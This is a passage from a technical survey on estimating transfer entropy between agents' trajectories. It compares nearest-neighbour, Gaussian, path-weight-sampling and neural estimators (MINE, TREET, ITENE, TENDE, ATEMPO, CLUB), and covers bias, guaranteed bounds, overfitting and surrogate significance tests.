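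A single moment rarely provides enough points, so Wollstadt and colleagues pool points across episodes and within short time windows, assuming that behaviour is stable within each window. In their brain-recording experiment, each person saw a picture of a face about 137 times. A 150-millisecond window then gave about 8,800 points, close to the 10,000 that had been enough in the simulations. Shorter windows would have tracked changes more closely but needed more repetitions.

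The researchers tested the method on two chaotic systems over 150 episodes of 3,000 steps. One system affected the other only during the middle third. They compared windows from before, during and after that period with surrogate data, in which they had broken the link by shuffling the episodes. Only the middle window showed significant influence. The estimated delay was 49 milliseconds, compared with a true delay of 45.

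In another test, influence rose gradually instead of switching on. The method detected it in simulations of both one-way and two-way influence, but once reported influence in the wrong direction, in a window where the real influence was weak. It was also less accurate about delays, and in one window it estimated a 10-millisecond delay as 4 milliseconds.

Most of the method's computing time is spent repeating every neighbour search on the surrogate data. For a typical brain-imaging study, Wollstadt and colleagues estimated that the analysis would take 240 weeks on one ordinary processor and 4.8 weeks on a graphics card.

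Pooling across episodes allows the agents to change during an episode, but it assumes that they change in the same way every time. Agents that learn between episodes violate this assumption. Wollstadt and colleagues suggest checking whether the mean and variance of the recordings differ between the first half of the episodes and the second. That check can miss a change in influence. For example, if B at first chooses left or right by tossing its own coin and later copies A's coin toss, B still goes left half the time, so its mean and variance stay the same. Estimating influence separately in the two halves would be a more direct test, although each estimate would use only half the data.

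### A comparison with exact values

Most tests of KSG on real data can't measure its error because the true transfer entropy is unknown. Das and ten Wolde developed path weight sampling, which computes the true value for any simulated system whose equations are known.

Such equations give the probability of any complete path of all the variables. Transfer entropy needs two less detailed probabilities: how likely B's next value is given B's own past, and how likely it is given both pasts. To get the first, path weight sampling holds one simulated path of B fixed, simulates many possible paths of A and any hidden variables, and weights each by how well it accounts for B's path. Every so often it drops paths with low weights and copies those with high ones, to avoid wasting computation on paths that are unlikely to have led to B's behaviour. The first probability is the weighted average of B's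 next-step probability over these paths.

The method estimates the second probability by holding A's path fixed as well and simulating only the hidden variables. It then averages the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities over many steps and many paths of A and B.

Path weight sampling has an error because it takes the logarithm of a sampled average, as the estimates with sampled messages do. The error disappears only as the number of simulated paths grows, although Das and ten Wolde call the result exact and unbiased. For their linear model, a formula gives 0.0390 nats per unit time and path weight sampling gave 0.0398, so the error appears to be small here. An analyst with only a log can't use the method, because it requires the system's equations.

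They compared it with other estimators on two systems. In the linear model, two variables affect each other and themselves in proportion to their values, with added noise. In the nonlinear model, the first two variables suppress each other, so the system can switch between two states, and a third variable quickly copies the second. For this model, they compared estimates of transfer entropy from the first variable to the third.

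A Gaussian estimator, tested alongside KSG, assumes that all the values jointly follow a normal distribution. Transfer entropy is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the variance of B's next value given its own past to the variance given both pasts. The table shows the results in units of 0.01 nats per unit time, with errors of two standard deviations.

| Method | Linear model | Data points | Nonlinear model | Data points |
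|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path weight sampling | 3.98 ± 0.06 | 1,600,000 | 4.23 ± 0.10 | 1,600,000 |
| Gaussian, full history | 3.90 ± 0.33 | 1,600,000 | 5.33 ± 0.46 | 1,600,000 |
| KSG, full history | 5.82 ± 0.07 | 160,000 | 2.25 ± 0.04 | 128,000 |
| KSG, single step | 8.98 ± 3.39 | 1,600,000 | 2.61 ± 3.48 | 1,600,000 |

The Gaussian estimator is accurate in the linear model, where its assumption holds, and about a quarter too high in the nonlinear one. KSG with full history is far off in both models, in opposite directions. Its error bars are the narrowest in the nonlinear model and nearly the narrowest in the linear one, but they measure only how much the estimate varies between repetitions, not its bias.

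Das and ten Wolde used about a tenth as much data for KSG as for the other methods, because larger nearest-neighbour searches would have taken too much computation. Even so, KSG took 76 hours of processor time in the linear model, compared with 1.9 hours for path weight sampling. They tried to remove the effect of sample size by fitting a straight line to estimates from three sample sizes and extrapolating to infinite data. They acknowledge that nobody knows how KSG's bias depends on sample size, so a straight line may be wrong.

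The sampling rate was a larger problem. The simulations record 100 steps per unit of time, so the true influence in one step of the linear model is only about 0.0004 nats. An error of 0.001 nats per step would become an error of 0.1 nats per unit of time, more than twice the true value. In the nonlinear model, KSG at the full sampling rate gave negative estimates, but true transfer entropy can't be negative. Keeping only every 50th step made the estimates positive, but they kept changing as the history grew. They levelled off only when the researchers kept every 100th step. For the linear model, the researchers kept every 40th step.

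Dropping steps changes the true value as well as the estimate. For the linear model, keeping every 40th step lowers the full-history transfer entropy, calculated from standard formulas, from 3.90 to about 2.64 in the table's units. KSG returned 5.82, more than double the lower value. The history included up to about 60 past values of each variable, so KSG was searching for neighbours in more than 100 dimensions.

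Analysts often avoid long histories by using only the last value of each variable. In the linear model, the exact single-step value is 9.87, about two and a half times the full-history value, because B's earlier behaviour contains information about A that a single past value leaves out. KSG's single-step estimate of 8.98 is reasonably close to the exact single-step value, but reporting it as the full transfer entropy would overstate the influence by more than a factor of two. In the nonlinear model, the single-step estimate is so uncertain that it is compatible with both zero and the exact full-history value.

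These are only two systems, and another analyst might have chosen different settings. Das and ten Wolde tried many settings before choosing theirs, and they had exact values available for comparison. They also cite an argument that the KSG estimate depends so much on its settings that it may be reliable only for deciding whether influence is zero.

### Strong dependence, many dimensions and guarantees

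KSG estimates have an upper limit, which very strong influence can exceed. The nearest $k-1$ points in the full space are also closer than $r_i$ in every smaller space, so $n_{b'b}+1$ and $n_{ba}+1$ are both at least $k$. The estimate is therefore at most the average of $\psi(n_b+1)-\psi(k)$. For the point in the worked example, where $n_b$ is 40, the limit is 2.45 nats.

Since $n_b+1$ can't exceed $N$, the estimate is at most $\psi(N)-\psi(k)$. With 1,000 points and four neighbours, that is 5.65 nats. Estimating a true influence of 10 nats would take at least 77,000 points, and each further nat multiplies the minimum by about 2.7. More generally, Shuyang Gao, Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan showed in 2015 that estimators that assume uniform density around each point need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true mutual information.

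When two quantities depend strongly on each other, their values lie in a thin band, like a diagonal line across a square. A cube wide enough to contain four points extends beyond the band on both sides and is mostly empty, but the estimator treats the points as spread evenly through it. More data improves the estimate only once the cubes are narrower than the band.

The band can appear even when A has no effect on B, because B's next position depends strongly on its last one whenever the sampling rate is high. Das and ten Wolde think this is the likely reason for the negative values in their nonlinear model.

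Each added dimension also requires more data. Finding four neighbours within a cube whose sides are a tenth of the range takes about 4,000 evenly spread points in three dimensions, 400,000 in five and 400 billion in eleven. Real trajectories usually need fewer, because smooth movement doesn't fill the whole space. But five past values of each agent, plus the target's next value, make eleven dimensions, and the growing need for data is one reason to consider neural estimators instead.

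As the number of independent samples from a continuous density grows without limit, the cubes shrink, the density inside each becomes nearly uniform, and the bias disappears. With a finite record, any guarantee of accuracy requires assuming that the density varies slowly. Suppose A's position is a random number between 0 and 1. B moves somewhere in the left half of its range if the third decimal digit of A's position is even, and somewhere in the right half if it is odd. The true influence is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But if the nearest neighbours differ by a hundredth in A's position, their third digits are unrelated, so the estimate is close to zero, and the analyst can't detect the error from the neighbour counts.

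Dependence between successive points weakens the theory further. Excluding neighbours that are close in time helps, but a record of 100,000 steps may still contain only a few dozen independent stretches of behaviour.

Some other estimators do have guarantees. In *Causal Feature Selection via Transfer Entropy*, Bonetti, Metelli and Restelli (2023) use transfer entropy to decide which data sources to leave out of a prediction. They prove that ignoring a source raises the smallest possible mean squared error by at most $2M^2T$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the predicted quantity and $T$ is the transfer entropy from the ignored source, given the sources kept. If B's values lie between −1 and 1 and the transfer entropy from A to B is 0.02 nats, ignoring A when predicting B raises this error by at most 0.04.

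That limit is valid only if $T$ is right. An estimator that returned half the true value would give a limit of 0.02, and the actual loss could be higher. To allow for estimation error, Bonetti and colleagues use an existing error bound for a kernel estimator, which smooths the data to estimate densities, but that bound doesn't apply to KSG.

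## What do neural estimators add, and where do they fail?

Neural networks can estimate transfer entropy in spaces with dozens of dimensions, where nearest-neighbour estimates can fall almost to zero. In *TENDE*, Galeano Muñoz, Bounoua and colleagues (2026) simulated a 70-dimensional system with a true transfer entropy of 14.5 nats. From 10,000 samples, a nearest-neighbour estimator gave 0.8 nats and their own neural estimator gave 6.9, still less than half the true value. Neural estimators can also give positive estimates when there is no influence, especially if the network has memorised its training data.

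### Telling real pairs from mismatched ones

Suppose an analyst has a record of A's actions and B's responses. She can shuffle the responses so that each action is paired with a response from another moment. If the agents act independently, the real and shuffled pairs look alike. The easier it is to tell them apart, the higher the mutual information between actions and responses.

The Donsker–Varadhan bound turns this idea into a number. For any function $f$ that gives each pair a score,

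$$I(A;B) \;\ge\; \mathrm{E}_{\text{real}}\,[f(a,b)] - \ln \mathrm{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{f(a,b)}\big].$$

The right-hand side equals the mutual information when $f$ is the logarithm of the ratio of a pair's probability among real pairs to its probability among mismatched pairs, plus any constant. Any other function gives a lower value.

In the example where A tosses a fair coin and B copies it with probability 0.8, let $f$ be 1 if the two actions agree and 0 if they don't. Real pairs then score 0.8 on average. Mismatched pairs agree half the time by chance, so the other term is ln (0.5e + 0.5) = 0.620. The bound is 0.180 nats, close to the true 0.193. If $f$ were 5 instead of 1 when the actions agree, the bound would be −0.314, because the exponential gives heavy weight to high scores on mismatched pairs.

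Belghazi and colleagues' 2018 estimator, MINE, uses a neural network as $f$ and trains it to make the bound as high as possible. Transfer entropy is harder, because the analyst also has to account for B's past. Luxembourg, Tsur and Permuter (2024), in *TREET*, do this by comparing B's next value with random values from a reference distribution $r$:

$$T_{A\to B} = D\big(p(b'\mid b,a)\,\|\,r\big) - D\big(p(b'\mid b)\,\|\,r\big).$$

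As in the nearest-neighbour formulas, $b'$ is B's next value, $b$ is B's past and $a$ is A's past, and each divergence is an average over those pasts. The method goes from a trajectory to an estimate as follows:

1. Cut the record into short windows, each ending with B's next value.
2. Make a copy of each window in which a random number from B's range replaces that value.
3. Train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to score real windows above altered ones. Train another that sees only B's part of each window.
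4. Compute the Donsker–Varadhan bound for each network and subtract.

Luxembourg and colleagues also include A's action from the same step as B's response, which most definitions of transfer entropy leave out. Their values can therefore differ from other estimates even without any error.

They prove that the estimate converges to the true value as the record grows, if the agents' behaviour is stationary and the transformers are flexible enough. The proof doesn't establish how long the record must be, or guarantee that training will find the best scoring function.

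Subtracting one divergence from the other can also magnify errors. Suppose B's past alone is enough to predict its next position to within 1% of its range. Both divergences are then at least ln 100, or 4.6 nats, even if A adds only 0.1 nats. A 5% error in either divergence is 0.23 nats, more than twice A's influence.

Luxembourg and colleagues tested the method on communication channels, where a formula gives the maximum information that a sender can transmit. They trained another network to choose the sender's signals to maximize the estimated transfer entropy. The estimates were close to the known maximum over a range of noise levels, but the error grew with the number of dimensions.

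### Estimating ratios with a classifier

An analyst can also train an ordinary classifier to tell real pairs from mismatched ones, then work out the probability ratio from its output. Zhang, Simeone and colleagues (2019), in *ITENE*, describe the steps:

1. Label the real pairs 1 and the shuffled pairs 0.
2. Set aside part of each group for the final estimate.
3. Train the classifier on the rest to give the probability $c$ that a pair is real.
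4. Convert each output to odds, $c/(1-c)$.
5. Put the logarithm of the odds into the Donsker–Varadhan bound as $f$, using the pairs set aside.

In the copying example, the actions match in 80% of real pairs (40% for each of the two actions) and 50% of mismatched pairs. A perfect classifier therefore gives a matching pair a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5), or 0.615, of being real. The odds are 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which is the ratio in the mutual information formula.

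For transfer entropy, Zhang and colleagues apply the method twice and subtract:

$$T_{A\to B} = I(a;\,b',b) - I(a;\,b).$$

They show that the estimate can be very noisy even if the classifier is perfect. For a long record of $N$ steps, its variance is at least

$$\frac{e^{I(a;b',b)} + e^{I(a;b)} - 2}{N}.$$

The noise depends on all the information that A's past shares with B, including what B's own past contains. Suppose A has no influence on B but follows it so closely that both terms are 8 nats. With 10,000 steps, the standard deviation of the estimate is at least 0.77 nats, even though the true value is zero.

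Zhang and colleagues reduce the noise by clipping, which limits how large or small each odds value can be in the average over mismatched pairs. Clipping very high odds lowers that average and raises the estimate, so the result may no longer be a lower bound.

*ATEMPO* (Andrews, Kontras and colleagues, 2026) includes another classifier method, CCMI, in its comparison, using a version that estimates conditional mutual information directly instead of by subtraction. This version makes each mismatched example by taking A's past from one of the five moments when B's past was most similar. This preserves the usual connection between the two pasts, so the real examples differ only in the extra connection between A's past and B's next action. When the pasts have many dimensions, even the five closest moments may be quite different, and the estimate can then include information that B's past already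 provides.

Zhang and colleagues also estimate a different quantity, intrinsic transfer entropy, which aims to leave out information that A's and B's pasts provide only in combination. The definition replaces B's past with a noisy version $\bar b$ and takes the lowest conditional mutual information that any kind of noise can produce:

$$T^{\text{int}}_{A\to B} = \inf_{p(\bar b\mid b)} I(b';\,a\mid \bar b).$$

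In the earlier example where B goes right only if its own last move differed from A's, the ordinary transfer entropy is one bit. If noise completely hides B's last move, A's last move doesn't help predict B's next move, so the intrinsic transfer entropy is zero. An auditor who wants to know whether A's action changes what B does in a given situation would therefore miss this influence if they used the intrinsic measure.

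The estimator, ITENE, trains a network to add the noise, and alternates between retraining the classifiers and adjusting the noise to lower the estimate. If this search stops early, the estimate tends to be too high. But the search can also settle on noise for which the classifiers happen to underestimate the information, which lowers the estimate.

### Comparing predictive losses

Held-out influence can also estimate transfer entropy. One network predicts B's next action from both agents' pasts, another predicts it from B's past alone, and the analyst compares their average losses on new data. If B has few possible actions, the networks can output a probability for each.

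Continuous values require either bins or an assumption about the shape of the distribution. NJEE, a neural estimator of entropy, uses bins. The version that Andrews and colleagues tested sorts B's next value into eight equally likely bins, so its estimate can't exceed ln 8, or 2.08 nats, except through sampling error. The inputs keep their exact values, which avoids the false influence that binning B's past can create. But binning B's next value discards detail, and the estimates were too low on average in all seven systems they tested.

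AGM, by Kornai, Silva and Nikolaou, instead fits distributions of a chosen form. It can be accurate with little data if that form is right, but a longer record won't remove the error caused by a wrong form.

### Comparing two denoising networks

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. To estimate transfer entropy, the analyst adds random noise to B's next value and trains a network to predict that noise. If A influences B, A's past helps predict B's next value, so including it in the network's input changes the noise prediction.

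TENDE, the estimator by Galeano Muñoz and colleagues, uses one network for both predictions and switches A's past on and off. The steps are:

1. For each moment, collect B's next value and both pasts.
2. Add a random amount of noise to B's next value and leave the pasts unchanged.
3. Train the network to predict the noise, sometimes with A's past and sometimes without.
4. Average the squared difference between the two predictions over the data and all noise levels, with suitable weights.

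The formula uses scores. In diffusion models a score is the gradient of the log density, which shows how the probability changes as the noisy value moves. It equals minus the expected noise divided by the noise's standard deviation. If $S$ is the network's score and $y_\tau$ is B's next value after noise has been added up to diffusion time $\tau$, the estimate is

$$\hat T_{A\to B} = \int_0^{\tau_{\max}} \frac{g_\tau^2}{2}\;\mathrm{E}\,\big\|S(y_\tau\mid a,b) - S(y_\tau\mid b)\big\|^2\,d\tau,$$

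where $g_\tau$ sets how fast the noise enters. By the end the noise hides almost everything about the original value, so the formula leaves out only a negligible amount.

To check the formula, suppose A's value is standard normal and B's next value has variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ with A's. Neither agent has any memory. Let $s$ be the share of the noisy value's variance that still comes from A. The average squared difference between the exact scores works out as $s/(1-s)$. As the noise grows, $s$ falls from $\rho^2$ to zero at the rate $g_\tau^2 s$, so the integral becomes

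$$\frac12\int_0^{\rho^2}\frac{ds}{1-s} = -\frac12\ln(1-\rho^2).$$

This is the exact mutual information for two normal variables. With a correlation of 0.8 it is 0.511 nats.

TENDE needs a new network for every length of history. ATEMPO, by Andrews and colleagues, trains one network for all of them. During training, each example hides a random number of A's and B's past values, and the network also receives a code for which values are missing and the time of the example in the recording. After training, the analyst can ask for any combination of $k$ past values of A, $l$ past values of B and a time $t$:

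$$\hat T(k,l,t) = \frac{Z}{2}\;\mathrm{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_{k,l} - \epsilon_{0,l}\big\|^2.$$

Here $\epsilon_{k,l}$ is the noise the network predicts when given those values, $\epsilon_{0,l}$ is the noise it predicts without A, and $Z$ is a constant that depends on the noise schedule. The average covers moments near $t$.

Subtracting the estimate for $k-1$ past values from the estimate for $k$ shows how much the extra step adds, and so how long B takes to respond. A single network makes this difference less variable because its errors for neighbouring values of $k$ are similar and partly cancel. The correlation between these errors was 0.72 for ATEMPO, which uses a single network, and 0.05 for separately trained TENDE networks. The standard deviation of the difference was 0.008 nats for ATEMPO and 0.026 nats for TENDE.

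### How accurate were TENDE and ATEMPO?

Galeano Muñoz and colleagues tested neural estimates of transfer entropy on two simulated systems where the true value is known. In the linear system, one variable adds a fraction of its last value to the other. In the threshold system, one variable follows the other only when its own last value is high enough. They repeated each test five times with new data and a newly trained network, mostly with 10,000 samples. In one test, they increased the number of samples from 500 to 10,000, and the estimates approached the true value.

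They then tested higher dimensions, first by adding 35 dimensions of pure noise to each agent, which leaves the transfer entropy unchanged. In a separate test, they ran 35 independent copies of the system side by side, which multiplies the transfer entropy by 35. The table shows average estimates in nats for the threshold system. NPEET is a nearest-neighbour estimator, and the TENDE row uses the formula above.

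| Method | Added noise, true value 0.415 | Added noise, reverse direction, true value 0 | 35 copies, true value 14.53, 10,000 samples | 35 copies, 50,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENDE | 0.36 | 0.05 | 6.94 | 10.86 |
| AGM | 0.31 | 0.11 | 6.79 | 6.50 |
| MINE | 0.15 | −0.02 | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| NPEET | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TREET | −3.52 | −2.60 | −0.63 | −1.08 |

TENDE's estimates were the closest to the true value whenever there was influence, and they gained the most from extra data. AGM's estimates got slightly worse with five times as much data, which suggests that its assumed distributions were wrong for this system. In 35 copies of the linear system, AGM was the most accurate, and the TENDE variants were within 0.15 nats of the true value of 4.47 nats.

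TREET's large negative values may be partly due to its settings. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues used the defaults, and with 50,000 samples they had to shorten training because it became numerically unstable.

TENDE also overestimated influence in the tests, even where there was none. In the linear system with 35 copies, its variants' estimates averaged between 0.20 and 0.39 nats in the direction with no influence. With added noise dimensions instead of copies, the estimates were 0.20 to 0.25 nats where the true value was 0.128. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues write that all the variants correctly identify the direction with no influence, but an analyst who didn't know the true value could easily mistake 0.39 nats for real influence.

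For the real data, there was no known value to compare with. On the sleep recording that Schreiber had used, TENDE estimated two to three times as much transfer from breathing to heart rate as in reverse, while Schreiber had found more from heart rate to breathing. The TENDE paper cites his paper as agreeing with its result, but the directions are opposite. The two analyses used different estimators and histories, so the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong.

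Andrews and colleagues compared ATEMPO with neural and nearest-neighbour methods on seven simulated systems, with five random seeds each. One system was linear and one had a threshold, like those above. In three others, A had five dimensions, only one of which affected B. In the remaining two, A didn't shift B's average value, so linear methods would miss the influence. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value for four of the systems and for all seven.

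| Method | Linear | Threshold | Linear, with four irrelevant dimensions | B responds to the square of A's value | All seven systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATEMPO | 6.8 | 9.7 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| MINE | 8.5 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 11.9 |
| TENDE | 3.9 | 8.7 | 6.1 | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| CCMI | 5.1 | 2.8 | 79.4 | 20.9 | 24.0 |
| NJEE | 18.5 | 19.0 | 38.6 | 31.8 | 32.9 |
| NPEET | 6.7 | 2.1 | 93.1 | 90.8 | 56.0 |

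ATEMPO's mean error of 8.3% comes from its developers' own test. It was the most accurate method on only two of the seven systems, but it avoided the very large errors that most of the others made on at least one system. On four systems it underestimated the influence by 9% to 13% on average. It needed one training run per system to cover up to six past values of A and three of B, while the other methods needed 18 separate fits.

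Andrews and colleagues acknowledge that all seven systems are roughly Gaussian and have only one informative dimension. Agents' behaviour is often less regular. In another of their tests, sentences describe what a simulated signal is about to do. ATEMPO estimated 0.52 nats from the correct sentences, and still estimated 0.15 nats after the researchers shuffled the sentences in time, which removes their influence.

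The estimate may also grow with the length of the history. When Andrews and colleagues used ATEMPO to choose 48 useful delays from 336 hours of weather data, seven were in the last seven hours of the range. Removing delays from that band barely affected the forecasts. Andrews and colleagues suggest that the error grows as the network's two sets of inputs differ more, which could produce false estimates of influence at the longest delays.

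### Which estimates are bounds?

Most neural estimates of transfer entropy are neither lower bounds nor upper bounds. A lower bound can support a claim that A has at least a given amount of influence, and an upper bound can support a claim that it has at most a given amount.

A single Donsker–Varadhan estimate is a lower bound on mutual information if the analyst computes it on new data and has enough mismatched pairs to average the exponential accurately. TREET subtracts one such bound from another, so its estimate is too high if the bound for B's past alone is further below its true value than the other bound is below its own. Zhang and colleagues' subtraction has the same problem. The directly estimated version of CCMI could be a lower bound only if its mismatched examples correctly preserve the relationship between the two pasts.

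Held-out influence can also be too high or too low, because errors in its two predictors shift the estimate in opposite directions. Apart from sampling noise, it is a lower bound on the true influence only when both predictions come from one model averaged over A's known policy.

Pengyu Cheng and colleagues proposed an upper bound in 2020, called CLUB. It compares how probable B's responses are after A's real actions with how probable they are after randomly chosen ones:

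$$I_{\text{CLUB}} = \mathrm{E}_{p(a,b)}\ln p(b\mid a) - \mathrm{E}_{p(a)p(b)}\ln p(b\mid a).$$

When B's probabilities are unknown, vCLUB replaces $p(b\mid a)$ with a learned model $q(b\mid a)$. Its error is

$$I_{\text{vCLUB}} - I(A;B) = \mathrm{E}\,D\big(p(b)\,\|\,q(b\mid a)\big) - \mathrm{E}\,D\big(p(b\mid a)\,\|\,q(b\mid a)\big).$$

vCLUB is therefore an upper bound only if the model's predictions are at least as close to B's real responses as to B's average behaviour. In the copying example, the exact probabilities give 0.416 nats, above the true 0.193. A model that predicts copying with probability 0.7 gives 0.254, still an upper bound, but one that predicts 0.6 gives 0.122, which is too low. An analyst who uses vCLUB to show that influence is small must therefore first show that the model is accurate. To bound transfer entropy, she would also have to draw the random actions from moments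 when B had the same past.

Diffusion estimates can be too high or too low. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues show that if the scores with and without A's past have the same error, the error cancels. If A has no influence, the true scores are equal, but the formula squares the difference between the estimated scores, so any difference between their errors produces a positive estimate. Like model-implied influence, the formula measures how much the network's output changes with A, whether or not that change matches what B did.

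### The limit on guaranteed lower bounds

David McAllester and Karl Stratos proved in 2020 that no method can guarantee a high lower bound on mutual information from a small sample. If the guarantee must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution, the bound from $N$ samples can't exceed order $\ln N$.

To see why, suppose the record contains $N$ pairs of continuous values, all different. They may come from a continuous distribution with very high mutual information, or from a fixed list of $K$ pairs drawn earlier from that distribution, with each entry equally likely. If $K$ is $10N^2$, the chance that any pair from the list repeats in the record is about 5%. Without a repeat, nothing in the record distinguishes the two cases. The mutual information of the list can't exceed $\ln K$, so the analyst can't guarantee more than about $2\ln N + 2.3$ nats. With 10,000 pairs, that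 is 20.7 nats.

The Donsker–Varadhan bound has a tighter limit, since a sample of $N$ mismatched pairs can guarantee at most $\ln N$ nats. Suppose the function gives its highest score, $F$, to a kind of mismatched pair that occurs with probability $1/N$. The sample has a 37% chance of containing no pairs of this kind, yet they alone make the true average of $e^f$ at least $e^F/N$, whose logarithm is $F - \ln N$. The bound subtracts the logarithm of that average from the average score of real pairs, which is at most $F$, so a guarantee that allows for such unseen pairs can't exceed $\ln N$. For 10,000 pairs that is 9.2 nats, and a guarantee of 14.5 nats would need about two million.

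The result only rules out high bounds that are guaranteed without assumptions, so accurate estimates are still possible. For example, an analyst who knows that two agents follow a linear rule with normal noise only has to estimate a few coefficients, which she can do from a modest sample even when the influence is large. Her conclusion is only as reliable as that assumption, as AGM's results on the threshold system show.

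Galeano Muñoz and colleagues point out that the limit doesn't apply to TENDE because TENDE isn't a lower bound. For the same reason, its estimates lack a lower bound's guarantee. With 50,000 samples, TENDE's estimate of 10.86 nats was the closest to the true value in the test, but it was still 3.67 nats too low, and its standard deviation over five runs was only 0.10.

The limit rarely matters for agents with a few discrete actions. If B has nine actions, A's influence on B's next action can't exceed 2.20 nats, far below the limit of 9.2. The limit also doesn't explain why MINE returned only 0.92 nats from 10,000 samples of the 70-dimensional system. Poor training or a network that is too small could also keep an estimate low.

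### How overfitting creates influence

A flexible network can memorise a record instead of learning how B responds to A. Suppose A and B each toss a coin for 100 rounds, and a network predicts B's next action from A's last 20 actions. Almost every sequence of 20 occurs only once, so the network can memorise the action B took after each one. If it gives the correct action a probability of 0.99, its score on the training data is ln(0.99/0.5), or 0.683 nats. That is almost the maximum of 0.693, although A has no influence on B. On new rounds, an equally confident network would be right half the time and score −1.61 nats on average.

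The Donsker–Varadhan bound can produce larger errors when the data are continuous, because the number of B's actions no longer limits it. In a record of 10,000 unrelated pairs, the network can learn to give a huge score to each pair it has seen. If the mismatched pairs include every combination of A's and B's values, one in 10,000 is a real pair. The bound on the training data then approaches ln 10,000, so the analyst would report about 9.2 nats of influence between independent agents.

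Scoring on separate data exposes this, but randomly chosen steps from the same episodes may not be separate enough. Suppose B picks a favourite side at the start of each episode and then goes there 90% of the time, ignoring A. A's starting position is random and stays in the network's input throughout the episode, so the network can learn from the training steps which side B favoured for each starting position. If the analyst conditions only on B's last action, the held-out steps from those episodes give an estimated influence of 0.146 nats, even though A has no influence on B.

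In new episodes, A's starting position does not predict B's favourite side. If the network is just as confident on these episodes, its held-out influence estimate is −0.73 nats. The analyst should therefore assign each episode entirely to the training set or the scoring set, and use a third set of episodes if she needs to choose the network's settings or when to stop training.

In their comparison of methods, Andrews and colleagues scored NJEE on data set aside from training but MINE on the full sample. In a test where the delay between two variables changed, they trained ATEMPO on 8,000 steps and computed its estimates from those same steps.

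For diffusion methods, moving the usual formula to new episodes isn't enough, because a squared difference can never be negative. The analyst can instead compare how well the network removes noise with and without A's past. Let $\epsilon$ be the added noise, $\hat\epsilon_{ab}$ the prediction from both pasts and $\hat\epsilon_b$ the prediction from B's past alone. If both predictions are the best possible,

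$$\mathrm{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_b\|^2 - \mathrm{E}\,\|\epsilon-\hat\epsilon_{ab}\|^2 = \mathrm{E}\,\|\hat\epsilon_{ab}-\hat\epsilon_b\|^2.$$

The left-hand side, with the same weights over noise levels, gives the same transfer entropy, but it compares the predictions with the noise the analyst added. If the network has only memorised A's past, this estimate can fall below zero on new episodes.

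### When nearest neighbours are still better

Nearest-neighbour estimates were as accurate as the neural ones on Andrews and colleagues' simplest systems, and NPEET, a nearest-neighbour estimator, had the smallest error on the threshold system. But adding four irrelevant dimensions to the linear system made NPEET miss 93% of the influence. The neural methods' errors on that system ranged from 3.7% for ATEMPO to 79.4% for CCMI, so using a neural network doesn't by itself solve the problem of extra dimensions.

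Neural methods also need enough training data. Andrews and colleagues simulated three systems in which B's response delay switched halfway through 8,000 steps, then tested whether each method could find the delay in short windows. The table shows how often each method succeeded.

| Method | Windows of 125 steps | Windows of 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| NPEET, separate estimate for each window | 0.68 | 0.92 |
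| MINE, trained on each window | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| TENDE, trained on each window | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| ATEMPO, trained on each window without the time input | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| ATEMPO, trained once on all 8,000 steps | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ATEMPO did well on short windows only when it was trained on the whole recording. This approach works if the network can represent how behaviour changes over time. On another system, where the delay changed gradually, ATEMPO found the delay in six of eight windows, while NPEET found it in all eight.

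Nearest-neighbour methods need no training, so they usually run faster on small records. In the test with sentences, NPEET took about a twentieth of ATEMPO's time, while TENDE took about 16 times as long as ATEMPO. Galeano Muñoz and colleagues report about 20 minutes on a powerful graphics card to estimate both directions between two one-dimensional series of 10,000 steps. Nearest-neighbour methods can be slower than a neural estimator when the analyst wants estimates at many delays from a large record. For the weather data, ATEMPO took 1.8 hours, NPEET 2.6 and CCMI 4.4.

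TENDE and ATEMPO work with continuous values, so Andrews and colleagues had to add a little random noise to a signal with only four possible values. For an agent that chooses among a few discrete actions, a network that predicts the probability of each action is simpler, and its held-out score is easier to interpret.

The original tests of TREET, TENDE and ATEMPO used simulated equations or recordings of things such as sleep, weather and brain activity, not trajectories of interacting agents. The estimators' accuracy on agents' logs is therefore still unknown.

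## How can weak influence be told from none?

An analyst can tell weak influence from none by making altered copies of the record in which A can't have affected B, then estimating the influence in each. If the estimate from the original record is larger than nearly all of the others, it is probably not due to chance. With two actions per agent and one step of memory, about 480 independent steps give an 80% chance of detecting an influence of 0.01 nats, which is the true value when B copies A about 57% of the time.

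### The surrogate test

Researchers call the altered records surrogate data. The test works as follows:

1. Estimate the transfer entropy from A to B in the real record.
2. Make a surrogate by pairing B's actions with A's actions from other moments.
3. Estimate the transfer entropy again, with the same estimator and settings.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 hundreds or thousands of times.
5. Find the share of all the estimates, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one. This is the p-value.

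Suppose a record of 100 steps gives an estimate of 0.04 nats, and 17 of 999 surrogates give at least as much. The p-value is 18/1,000, or 0.018. Without any influence, an estimate this large would turn up about 2% of the time. Analysts often call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, which allows false positives in 5% of tests where there is no influence.

The surrogate test works with any estimator, because the surrogate estimates contain much the same bias as the real one. A neural estimator has to be retrained on every surrogate, or the surrogate estimates won't include the spurious influence that comes from memorising the training data.

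### What the surrogates have to preserve

A surrogate should remove what A's past adds to the prediction of B's next action and keep the relationship between B's next action and B's own past. The simplest way is to shuffle A's individual steps and leave B's record alone. Lizier points out that shuffling isn't valid when the analyst uses more than one step of A's history, because it breaks up those histories.

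For example, suppose A always alternates between left and right. Its last two moves are either left-right or right-left, but a shuffled record also contains left-left and right-right. If B has two actions and the analyst uses one step of its past, these extra histories raise the leading bias from $1/N$ to $3/N$. This makes the surrogate estimates too high, so the test can miss real influence.

Lizier lists several valid alternatives. The analyst can shuffle A's histories as whole units, shift A's series in time and wrap the end around to the beginning, or pair B's actions from one episode with A's actions from another. All three methods leave B's own sequence intact within each episode.

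| Surrogate | Keeps A's short histories | Keeps A's long streaks | Keeps events tied to a time in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle A's single steps | Only if one step long | No | No |
| Shuffle A's whole histories | Yes | No | No |
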